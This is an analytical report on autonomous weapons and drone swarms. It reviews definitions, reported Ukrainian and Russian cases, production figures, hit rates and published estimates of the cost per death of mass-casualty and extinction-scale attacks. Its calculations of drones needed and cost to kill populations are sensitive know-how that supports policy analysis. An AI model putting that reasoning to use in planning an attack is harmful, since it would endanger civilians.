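# Autonomous weapons and extinction-scale casualties: how losses could reach whole populations, and whether design can prevent it

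## What autonomous weapons are, and what counts as extinction scale

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets using sensor data, without a person approving each attack. A weapon of any shape or size that does this is autonomous. The US Department of Defense has used nearly the same definition since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

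An autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, point out that dozens of countries have for years protected warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles as a last defence. On the open sea, there are few bystanders for such a gun to hit by mistake. The present worry is that cheap drones and cheap machine vision bring automatic targeting into towns.

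Most military drones, by contrast, are flown remotely by a pilot who chooses the target. One example is the FPV (first-person-view) drone used in the war in Ukraine, a small, cheap attack aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Some FPV drones now automate the last seconds of the flight. The pilot marks a target, and software keeps the drone aimed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link and guided itself into what was probably a Russian tank. The drone was not an autonomous weapon, because a person had chosen the target.

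Software that proposes targets to people is used earlier in the process. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

The lines between these categories may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition should cover the whole chain of software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, not only the drone at the end of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for smaller changes, namely tighter definitions and an end to using "semi-autonomous",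 "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones that merely take off together are not a swarm. A swarm is not an autonomous weapon if a person must approve every attack.

### People, vehicles, machines

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre sorts these weapons by what they attack: people, crewed vehicles and installations, or other autonomous weapons. The classification is useful, though it also supports an argument, since Aguirre writes for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons aimed at people.

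He worries less about weapons that target crewed vehicles and installations. Their targets are more likely to be lawful military ones, and even if a state builds such weapons in great numbers, the damage still falls on an enemy's armed forces. Weapons that target other machines are a mixed case. He knows of nobody who wants to ban automatic defences on ships, but very good missile defences could upset the balance of nuclear deterrence, and autonomous weapons that fight one another might react too fast for people to intervene. These dangers are serious, but they reach whole populations through a larger war, and the weapons themselves cause few of the deaths.

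Anti-personnel autonomous weapons cause most of the concern because the number of people they can kill doesn't depend on how many people take part in the killing. With guns, aircraft and tanks, deaths grow roughly in line with the number of participants. When machines can find and attack people by themselves, whoever can afford more machines can kill more people without recruiting anyone. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person's decision directly kill many people with very little support structure. The term customarily covers only nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Aguirre's definition is broader, and a weapon can meet it while killing far fewer than a million people.

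He also expects armed groups and states to be readier to use these weapons than the older kinds. The weapons can target people by uniform, ethnic group or individual face, which may ease the user's conscience, and they leave the territory habitable. He grants that a more responsible user could use the same selectivity to spare children and the wounded. If a weapon's attraction is that it kills chosen people and spares the rest, its user has a reason to stop well short of killing everyone, which counts against the extinction scenario. Anyone proposing a route to extinction therefore has to explain why the selection would fail or why someone would want to kill indiscriminately.

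### What armies have in the field in late 2026

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use last-mile autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates machine vision on Russian drones to mid-to-late 2023, and on Ukrainian ones to demonstrations in March 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. Nobody has a reliable count of drones with such functions, but Salon puts them at a small percentage of the millions both armies have deployed.

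There is less evidence of weapons that select their own targets, though it is growing. Russia reportedly fielded one model, the V2U, in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found that it carried a computer for selecting targets, and examples recovered late that year no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need.

The best-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators concluded from the wreckage that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). Semafor's headline called the drone fully autonomous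 (*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026), while Salon calls the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, since people had picked the place. The drone narrowly meets the definition, because a person chose the area and the kind of object, and the machine chose the object. It was not an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, since its software was targeting tanks and people died because it missed.

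There is much less evidence for claims about autonomous attacks on people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without any human involvement in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, records that an earlier United Nations report of autonomous drones in Libya in 2020 was also never confirmed. The public evidence is therefore weakest for weapons that attack people autonomously, which matter most here. This is only modestly reassuring, because developers can, as Kramer notes, train such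 systems to recognise "person" as readily as "military truck".

Elsewhere, the programmes are large, but their autonomy is more limited or harder to verify. By late September 2026, the US Air Force had received its first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, which it describes as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon plans to have a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that an internal memo had set dates for the next steps. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, a claim no outsider has verified. The autonomy shown was in planning flight under jamming, not in choosing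 whom to attack. Some specialists in Ukraine still think talk of full autonomy is premature. One told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the operator will not disappear even in the medium term, because a drone that makes an error on a long flight alone could threaten friendly forces or civilians.

Public evidence rarely shows whether a person approved a given strike. A drone that waits for a human decision can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that does not; the differences are in the software and in what the operator did. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some of the Russian drones came down intact and that the computer was not encrypted. The drones had no antennas, so no one could have approved the attack in flight, but an operator could still have chosen a target before launch. The code showed that the drone was programmed to search for a type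 of object rather than a specific target.

Usually there is no such code to read. A drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video feed, as Small Wars Journal observes. Official statements do not make up for the missing evidence. Kyiv says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, yet Kramer reports that Ukraine too has tested self-targeting drones. A developer's claims may also be biased by an interest in selling the product.

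### The ladder of harm

Writers on this subject move quickly from "mass destruction" to "the end of humanity", though the two differ enormously in scale. Between them lies global catastrophe, for which there are working thresholds. In an early and influential definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković held that 10,000 deaths might not amount to a global catastrophe but 10 million would, even if some region escaped unharmed. Maas and colleagues set a lower threshold of at least one million deaths, occurring within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. They concede that any such threshold is contestable.

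The table lists these thresholds alongside the other levels, for a world population of about 8 billion. The figures for mass casualties and population-level loss are examples, since neither has an agreed number.

| Level of harm | Meaning | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties | Many dead in one attack or campaign | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Global catastrophe, lower threshold | A million dead across several regions within a few years | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
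| Global catastrophe, higher threshold | Ten million dead | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| Population-level loss | A large share of a country, or of the world, dead | 800 million | 1 in 10 |
| Extinction | Every human being dead, at once or because the survivors cannot sustain themselves | 8 billion | All |

An attack that kills 10,000 people would have to be 100 times deadlier to reach the lower threshold of a global catastrophe, one million deaths, and 8,000 times deadlier again to kill everyone. Evidence that autonomous weapons could kill a million people therefore does little to show that they could cause human extinction.

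The lower threshold also requires deaths in several regions, so a fleet that killed two million people in one country would not meet it, even though the loss might be population-level for that country. Even if nine in ten people worldwide died, about 800 million would remain, and whether humanity went extinct would depend on what happened to them.

### From a short film to a research question

The defining image of autonomous weapons in public debate comes from "Slaughterbots", a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with a professional crew and released in 2017. In it, a company head shows off tiny drones that recognise faces and kill. He tells his audience that a 25-million-dollar order buys enough of them to kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use the drones on members of parliament and politically active students.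 According to Weber, the film drew more than two million clicks within a few days. Russell said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction, because a user can launch as many as he likes. The film depicts massacre and political murder, but not an attempt to kill everyone.

Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI thought the film was beside the point. In their view, superintelligent AI can threaten humanity's existence and autonomous weapons cannot, so focusing on drones distracts from the larger problem. Aguirre replies that rivals will have to cooperate to control advanced AI, and that they could learn how on the easier case of drones. He may be right, but this argument supports working on drones without showing that they could kill everyone. He relies on his other arguments, about mass destruction and war between great powers, to show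 the danger itself. Weber, by contrast, thinks films like "Terminator", with their conscious and malevolent machines, draw attention away from weapons that engineers can already build.

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity* (2018), Alexey Turchin asked how many drones it would take to kill every person on Earth, estimated their cost, and recast the usual objections as conditions that would have to be met for extinction to happen. He judged extinction by drones alone "possible, but unlikely", and thought drones were much likelier to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. Parts of the paper are now out of date. Turchin thought it would be at least five to ten years before a system that could target people independently would fit on a chip for a small drone. Eight years later, a consumer minicomputer was picking out a narrow kind of target over Zaporizhzhia.

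Two questions remain open. The first is whether autonomous weapons could cause population-level loss or extinction, whether through swarms killing people directly, someone turning an armed fleet on civilians, or automated fighting setting off a nuclear war. The second is whether the weapons, and the institutions that control them, can be designed to prevent it.

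## Published estimates of how many people a swarm could kill

Every published figure for the number of people a swarm could kill is a projection. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, looked for attacks by true swarms and found none. The nearest case was a January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria by home-made drones that flew together but did not coordinate. Accounts differ on the number of drones. Kallenborn counts 13 in the study and ten in a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, while Turchin gives 31. Russia said it had stopped them all and nobody was hurt. The rebels who claimed the attack said they had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn could not confirm this. Maas and colleagues say Israel used swarms in Gaza in May 2021 to locate, identify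 and strike targets, but they give no death toll.

Published estimates of how many people a swarm could kill start from the price of a drone and rely on assumptions for most of the other inputs, because there is so little to measure.

### Why deaths could rise with the number of machines

The number of remotely piloted drones a group can use, like the number of guns or tanks, depends on how many people it has. Russell (2022) argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that a small terrorist group can fly only a few such drones but could launch a very large number of autonomous ones, because they need no pilots.

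Russell doesn't think a handful of home-made autonomous weapons would change much. With either kind of drone, he expects casualties in an atrocity to rise from double to triple digits. He fears large numbers of autonomous weapons, which he thinks could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. He offers no calculation for those totals, and "casualties" normally includes the wounded, so they are not estimates of deaths.

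He had made the same case in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*. Swarms of robot tanks did not worry him much because, he said, a new American tank cost around $9 million and there were far cheaper ways to kill a city's inhabitants. He worried more about small drones, because full autonomy makes them "cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He thought a working prototype was already possible and that the remaining barrier was mass production.

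Kallenborn reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of an operator's attention. Someone controlling a swarm has to follow many sensor feeds at once, keep the drones working together and decide when each should fire. Operating ordinary military drones is already hard, and about a third of the US Air Force operators in the focus group for a 2017 RAND study showed signs of burnout. Giving every attack drone its own operator would be infeasible for a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. Kallenborn therefore expects that a massive swarm would have to move and choose targets by itself. Money and the software that coordinates the swarm would then limit its size.

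There is evidence that one controller can launch and steer many drones at once. In October 2016 a US Navy jet released 103 small drones that communicated with one another and flew in formation. According to Kallenborn's *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021), engineering students had created the swarm. Kallenborn also cites the chip maker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. Russell notes that the big aerial displays are centrally controlled. These are actual counts, but the drones were unarmed and had no people to find, so the counts don't indicate how many people an armed fleet would kill.

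The argument doesn't depend on the drones communicating as a swarm, as long as a great many are launched together and each can find a person by itself. Coordination would mainly reduce wasted effort and help against defences.

Autonomous weapons don't need people to aim them, but people still have to manufacture, store, transport and maintain them. A commenter on Aguirre's essay objected that an order for hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines is a large industrial undertaking, well beyond a terrorist group. This is a good argument against the idea that a lone fanatic could acquire a fleet able to kill a city. It is weaker against Aguirre's definition of a weapon of mass destruction, which depends on how many people have to take part once the weapons exist. Nuclear weapons also need a vast industry to make them, and nobody doubts that they are weapons of mass destruction.

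The claim that accurate machines would spare civilians also depends on how often they are used. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) observed that people who make this claim assume autonomous weapons would not change the number or circumstances of killings. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack as a soldier, but is so cheap that there are ten times as many attacks, mistaken deaths rise fivefold.

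### A simple model of the toll

The published estimates differ mostly in what they assume about four quantities:

deaths = units launched × share that arrive × share that get past defences × share that kill

The death toll cannot exceed the number of people exposed to the attack. In the formula, each unit kills at most one person, an assumption Turchin also makes. Maas and colleagues note that a larger weapon could kill more people, but the bottleneck would then be the supply of munitions rather than drones.

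Because the shares multiply, moderate losses at each stage compound quickly. If 80 per cent of units succeed at each of the three stages, about half of all units kill someone. If 30 per cent succeed at each stage, fewer than three in a hundred do, and each death takes about 37 units. The cost per death is the cost of launching one unit divided by the product of the three shares, so it is about 19 times as high at the lower rates. These percentages are only examples, but field data on drone losses can test some of the assumptions behind published estimates.

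Deaths rise in proportion to the number of units only if the shares stay constant as the fleet grows, and they could rise or fall. Kallenborn thinks large swarms could overwhelm defences that would stop a small one, in which case doubling the fleet would more than double the deaths. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger turned think-tank analyst, told Breaking Defense that the incentive to invest in countermeasures grows with the threat. Both could be right over different periods. A defender has little time to adapt during a surprise attack that lasts an hour, but much more during a campaign that lasts months. An attempt to kill a whole population would probably look more like a campaign.

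### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre's 2020 calculation is the best known for a single attack. He supposes that mass production could cut the price of a small anti-personnel drone to $100 and that half of the drones would succeed. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. He doubles this to allow for delivery, which gives $40 million, or $400 per death.

Aguirre assumed these numbers rather than measuring them. The $100 is a guess about near-future manufacturing, and the doubling for delivery is a round allowance. The 50 per cent combines all three shares in the formula, and he does not say how many drones he expects to lose at each stage. Changing these inputs changes the result a great deal. If one drone in twenty succeeded instead of one in two, a death would cost $4,000 and the attack $400 million. If the drones also cost $1,000 each, a death would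 cost $40,000 and the attack $4 billion. That is a hundred times Aguirre's figure, though many states could still afford it. The commenter on his essay thought a higher price likely, because drones with a useful range cost several hundred or several thousand dollars.

Aguirre compares his $40 million figure with a simulated nuclear strike. A 100-kiloton warhead on the centre of San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people and injure 400,000. Each such warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concludes that the drones would be about as cost-effective to make and use, and far cheaper to develop. He also expects the drones to improve as technology advances, while nuclear weapons largely will not.

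The $25 million sales pitch in "Slaughterbots" is fiction, but it happens to be on the same order as Aguirre's estimate. At $400 a death, $25 million would pay for 62,500 deaths, or half of a city of 125,000 people.

When Aguirre wrote, the drones in his calculation lay in the near future. Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, thinks they are now close. In *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Choussat (2026) concludes that drones can already do most of what an attacker would need to kill indiscriminately, because this requires much less capability than picking out protected military targets on a battlefield. He expects such weapons to appeal more to rogue states seeking a deterrent than to the great powers, and thinks that whether they arrive in five, ten or fifteen years matters less than whether governments prepare for them.

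If Choussat is right, critics can no longer object to Aguirre's estimate on the grounds that the machines are too primitive. But the fact that one drone can find a person doesn't establish how many of 200,000 would reach their targets, or what the swarm would cost. His conclusion is a judgement about capability, and nobody has tested it by measuring the effect of a mass attack.

### From one city to everyone

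In 2018, Turchin estimated that enough drones to kill everyone in the world would cost $300 billion. He took a price of $30 from an online listing for a small camera drone, rounded the world's population up to ten billion and assumed one death per drone.

The $30 figure was the real price of a toy drone. Turchin assumed that a drone this cheap could be made to kill, that there would be no defence, and that every drone would reach its victim. He acknowledges that the model is oversimplified. He thought that delivery alone would cost more than the drones, and that $300 billion was already more than terrorists or superpowers could afford.

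Most of the gap between Turchin's $30 a death and Aguirre's $400 comes from what each counts. Aguirre's drone costs a little over three times as much, he assumes half will fail, and he doubles the total to cover delivery. With the same failure rate and delivery allowance, Turchin's estimate would be $120 a death, or $1.2 trillion for ten billion people.

He then estimated how far the price of a drone might fall. He judged that no superpower would pay more than about $100 billion for such a weapon, based on the cost of the largest military projects, such as a new class of nuclear-armed submarines. Killing ten billion people within that budget would require drones that cost at most $10 each, even if none failed. He used a standard calculator for economies of scale, which showed the cost per drone falling to a seventh when production rose a thousandfold, equivalent to a fall of about 18 per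 cent with each doubling. Starting from a bulk price of just under $10, this gave roughly $1.30 a drone, and he concluded that $100 billion could buy tens of billions of them.

This is a long extrapolation. The thousandfold rise starts from a market forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put sales in 2020 at about five million. The price also depends on making tens of billions of drones, so it isn't evidence that anyone could afford to start making them.

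Aguirre's own calculation covers only 100,000 deaths. A simple extrapolation at $400 per death puts the cost of killing eight billion people at $3.2 trillion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), put the world's military spending in 2025 at $2.887 trillion, of which the United States, China and Russia accounted for $1.48 trillion. Unlike the figures for drones, this total comes from actual spending data. Killing everyone would cost about 11 per cent more than all the world's armed forces spend in a year, and more than twice what the three largest spenders do. The sum is enormous but not unthinkable, since SIPRI puts world military spending at only 2.5 per cent of global output, and a builder who spread the cost over ten years would need the equivalent of about a ninth of that spending each year.

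The $3.2 trillion estimate is flawed because it uses the same cost for every death. An attacker who wants 100,000 deaths can choose a crowded place where nobody expects an attack, but can't do that eighty thousand times. As the attack goes on, the survivors are on average harder to find and reach, so each further death takes more drones.

Suppose that drones search at random and that half of them kill someone at first, as Aguirre assumes, but that their success rate then falls in proportion to the number of people left. When half of humanity is dead, one drone in four succeeds; when nine in ten people are dead, one in twenty does. The number of survivors after N billion drones is then 8 billion × e^(−N/16). At $200 per drone launched, including delivery, the costs compare as follows:

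| People left alive | Cost at a constant $400 a death | Cost if survivors become harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 800 million | $2.9 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
| 800,000 | $3.2 trillion | $29 trillion |
| Fewer than one | $3.2 trillion | $73 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the $3.2 trillion that was estimated to be enough to kill everyone would leave about 2.9 billion people alive. Killing the rest would raise the total cost to about 25 years of the world's present military spending, and most of that money would be spent on killing a tiny fraction of the victims.

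The assumptions are invented for illustration, and they favour the attacker by leaving out everything people would do to save themselves. An attack on one district might be over before most residents heard of it, but an attack on the whole world would take longer, and after the first day billions of people would know to stay indoors or leave the cities. Delivery would also cost more. Doubling the price of the drones may be enough to cover delivery to a city from nearby, but it is far too little for scattered farms, mountain villages and small islands, where drones may have to travel a long way to reach a few people.

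Random search is also pessimistic because drones that shared information could avoid places they had already searched. And if drones ever cost Turchin's $1.30 each, price alone would be a weak protection. With the same failure rate and the same doubling for delivery, the total would fall from $73 trillion to a little under $1 trillion. The attacker would still need to make some 365 billion drones, or about 45 per person, and get them everywhere without being stopped. The case against extending the estimate to eight billion people therefore depends less on cost than on production, distance, shelter and defence.

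### Whether a swarm belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Kallenborn's study is the fullest argument for calling some swarms weapons of mass destruction. He found existing definitions of little help. Seth Carus, whose review he relies on, counted 20 in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, which doesn't help decide whether to add a new one. Others are based on the number of deaths and would include things that aren't weapons, such as the airliners of 11 September 2001.

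Kallenborn asks why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as special, and finds three reasons. They can do far more harm than other weapons, they can't spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, through radiation, poison or disease, which call for unusual defences. He checks swarms against each reason and concludes that one kind qualifies: the armed, fully autonomous swarm, which moves and picks its targets without human control.

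On harm, Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones. He gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 heavily armed drones, which would meet virtually any definition of mass casualties. By itself, the example proves little, since 10,000 heavily armed aircraft with pilots would meet the definition too. The swarm differs because it needs no pilots, so Kallenborn's argument from scale relies on Russell's. He also says that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction.

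On sparing civilians, he argues that software can't reliably judge who is a lawful target. It would have to tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow, and recognise that someone holding a rifle may be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that also moves by itself may make these errors in places its users never meant it to go. He limits his claim to the near term and acknowledges the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that machines may one day be better at this than people, which would remove half of the case for the label if it proved right.

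As for unusual ways of killing, swarms have none. A drone is a new way to carry familiar weapons, and Kallenborn doesn't claim otherwise.

Aguirre agrees about the label but stresses how selective these weapons can be. The two positions are compatible because a machine may be able to recognise a uniform or a face but not judge whether the person is wounded or surrendering.

Some specialists question this comparison. In *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, published by the University of Surrey, the political theorist Alex Leveringhaus responds to a lecture by Russell. He accepts that one could make a case for banning small anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but finds it unclear that they are on a par with weapons of mass destruction, and remarks that any weapon can be abused.

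Kallenborn writes, in a passage that Maas and colleagues quote, that swarms could cause as much death and destruction as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but are unlikely to match most other major nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues put the death toll at no fewer than 140,000 in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, while Kallenborn gives ranges of about 90,000 to 146,000 and 39,000 to 80,000. His claim that a swarm could kill as many people is a judgement, and no trial or attack supports it. At Aguirre's prices, killing 140,000 people would take 280,000 drones and $56 million.

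If the judgement is correct, one such attack would be among the worst massacres in history, but it would take about seven, in several regions, to reach the lower threshold for a global catastrophe.

*Swarms of Mass Destruction* likens swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear ones. It summarises a talk that Kallenborn gave in February 2021 and comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The word "non-contagious" matters for extinction, because the number of deaths from a contagious disease need not depend on how much of it the attacker produced. The disease multiplies in each person it infects, whereas somebody has to build and deliver another drone for every further victim.

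Kallenborn also doubts that swarms would make good strategic deterrents. A deterrent has to work reliably, and an opponent has many more ways to stop drones than a nuclear missile. He thinks swarms would be most effective against people with little protection, such as infantry in the open or crowds of civilians.

### What other weapons of mass destruction cost

If swarms kill no more people than older weapons, states would need another reason to choose them, and Aguirre argues that swarms are cheaper. Maas and colleagues tested this claim against published cost estimates for nuclear weapons, whose exact costs are secret. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a B-52 bomber that carries 20 of them costs another $42 million. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million.

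Aguirre's estimate of $40 million for 100,000 deaths falls within the North Korean range but is high compared with the American bomb. One B61 and a twentieth of a bomber cost $7 million, or $70 a death if they killed 100,000 people, which is less than a fifth of Aguirre's $400. That toll is also an assumption, and the prices exclude development costs. A state that already has nuclear weapons would therefore save nothing by replacing them with drones, but a state without them might save a great deal.

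For chemical and biological weapons, Maas and colleagues found few recent estimates, so they use a 1969 United Nations study. It put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological ones. Maas and colleagues warn that these figures are probably well out of date and unlikely to reflect what modern weapons would do to modern societies. The figures also aren't directly comparable with Aguirre's $400, because they count casualties over an area instead of deaths, in dollars worth several times as much as today's. A direct comparison would make drones look cheaper than nuclear and chemical weapons, whereas the B61 example suggests that nuclear weapons are cheaper than drones. Only the gap between biological weapons and the rest is wide enough to hold even if the estimates are quite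 inaccurate, so the list can't establish how the others rank.

Maas and colleagues conclude that, on cost alone, swarms might look less effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. They expect nuclear-armed forces to add swarms to their arsenals rather than replace their nuclear weapons with them. Cost aside, swarms may also attract buyers because drones may depend much less than nuclear and chemical weapons do on materials whose sale governments control, such as fissile material and toxic substances.

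## How production, range, shelter and defence limit the killing

An attacker who could obtain drones more easily than plutonium would still have to make enough of them, bring them within range of people and get past any shelter or defences. The war in Ukraine provides evidence on all three problems, because both armies use small attack drones by the million. Nearly all of these drones have human pilots, so the war provides much more evidence about the aircraft and the defences against them than about software that could replace the pilots.

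### Millions of drones a year

Maas and colleagues judged swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, partly because the world made so few armed drones. They relied on a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence publisher, that over the next decade buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones but only 2,000 attack drones.

That forecast was far too low. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims to make 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). At the present rate, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since Jane's probably meant large aircraft that fire missiles and fly home, and Zelensky's total may include unarmed drones. But Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament,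 expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

Ukraine's defence ministry said in October 2026 that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) overstates the rise, because 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 per cent.

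Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in РБК-Украина's *В этом году в Украине произвели 8-9 миллионов FPV-дронов* (2026). It makes far fewer Gerans, its version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that destroys itself on impact. Ukrainian intelligence estimated Geran production for August at about 5,800 a month, or 190 a day (LB.ua, *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи*, 2026). That is well below the 1,000 drones a day that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January that Russia planned to produce (Литвин, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*, 2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) puts Russia's drone order for the year above 100,000. These totals may include other types of drone, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. Output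 could also rise. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that captured plans set aside $12 billion for these weapons in 2027.

Annual output also overstates how many drones a country can launch at once. Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in stock in August, roughly a month's production. According to LB.ua, Russia saves up for its largest attacks, launching 150 to 200 drones a day while the stock builds and then 600 to 1,000 in a single attack. The attacker's stock would limit the scale of a single massacre, but in a campaign against a whole population the limit would soon become how fast its factories could make more drones.

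The United States is well behind. In December 2025, the Pentagon set out plans to buy 30,000 small attack drones in the first round of its Drone Dominance programme at about $5,000 each, and to bring the price down to about $2,300 by the last round. UA.News reports an additional order of 1,320 drones from a Ukrainian company. China publishes no figure for its output of attack drones, but it dominates the civilian market and supplies parts to both sides in Ukraine. LB.ua reports that Russia's newest jet-powered Geran consists mostly of Chinese components.

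Given these numbers, the small size of the military market no longer rules out killing a million people, so one part of Maas and colleagues' argument is out of date. At the two drones per death that Aguirre assumed, that would take two million drones, or about ten weeks of Ukraine's output. Maas and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that determined states might step up production and that attacks on a catastrophic scale might become feasible if the whole commercial industry turned to weapons.

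The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the forecast. They doubted that very small drones could carry a lethal weapon over a useful distance, and they noted that states already own weapons at least as destructive and that a count of drones leaves out delivery. Existing industry also falls far short of making enough drones for extinction. Even if every second drone killed someone, eight billion deaths would take 16 billion drones, which is 1,600 years of Ukraine's present output.

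### How many drones it takes to kill someone

The best public estimates of how often FPV drones hit are below Aguirre's 50 per cent. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a Royal United Services Institute report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025), found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Choussat estimates that 75 per cent of all drones manufactured fail.

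Jakub Jajcay, who flew FPV drones as a foreign volunteer, had somewhat better results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Many of the successful sorties hit targets that another weapon had already struck.

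Drones nevertheless cause most of the casualties. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides, and up to 80 per cent in some battles. Choussat gives 80 per cent for the war as a whole. The shares can be this high even though many drones fail, because the armies launch so many. They also partly reflect drones replacing other weapons. For example, a shortage of artillery shells raises the drones' share without making any drone more lethal.

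Ukraine's defence ministry said it had supplied about 3 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukraine counted about 820,000 hits confirmed on video that year, including about 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. These official figures imply roughly 3.7 drones supplied per confirmed hit and 12.5 per soldier killed or seriously wounded.

| Measure | Drones per hit or casualty |
|---|---|
| Aguirre's assumption, per death | 2 |
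| Ukraine 2025, per confirmed hit on anything | 3.7 |
| Ukraine 2025, per soldier killed or seriously wounded | 12.5 |
| The same, per death, if half of those soldiers died | 25 |

The last row is only an illustration, because Ukraine doesn't separate the dead from the wounded. The other ratios are crude too, because some of the 3 million drones were still in storage at the end of the year and some of the hits came from other kinds of drone. Ukrainian units also earn points for recorded hits and can exchange those points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

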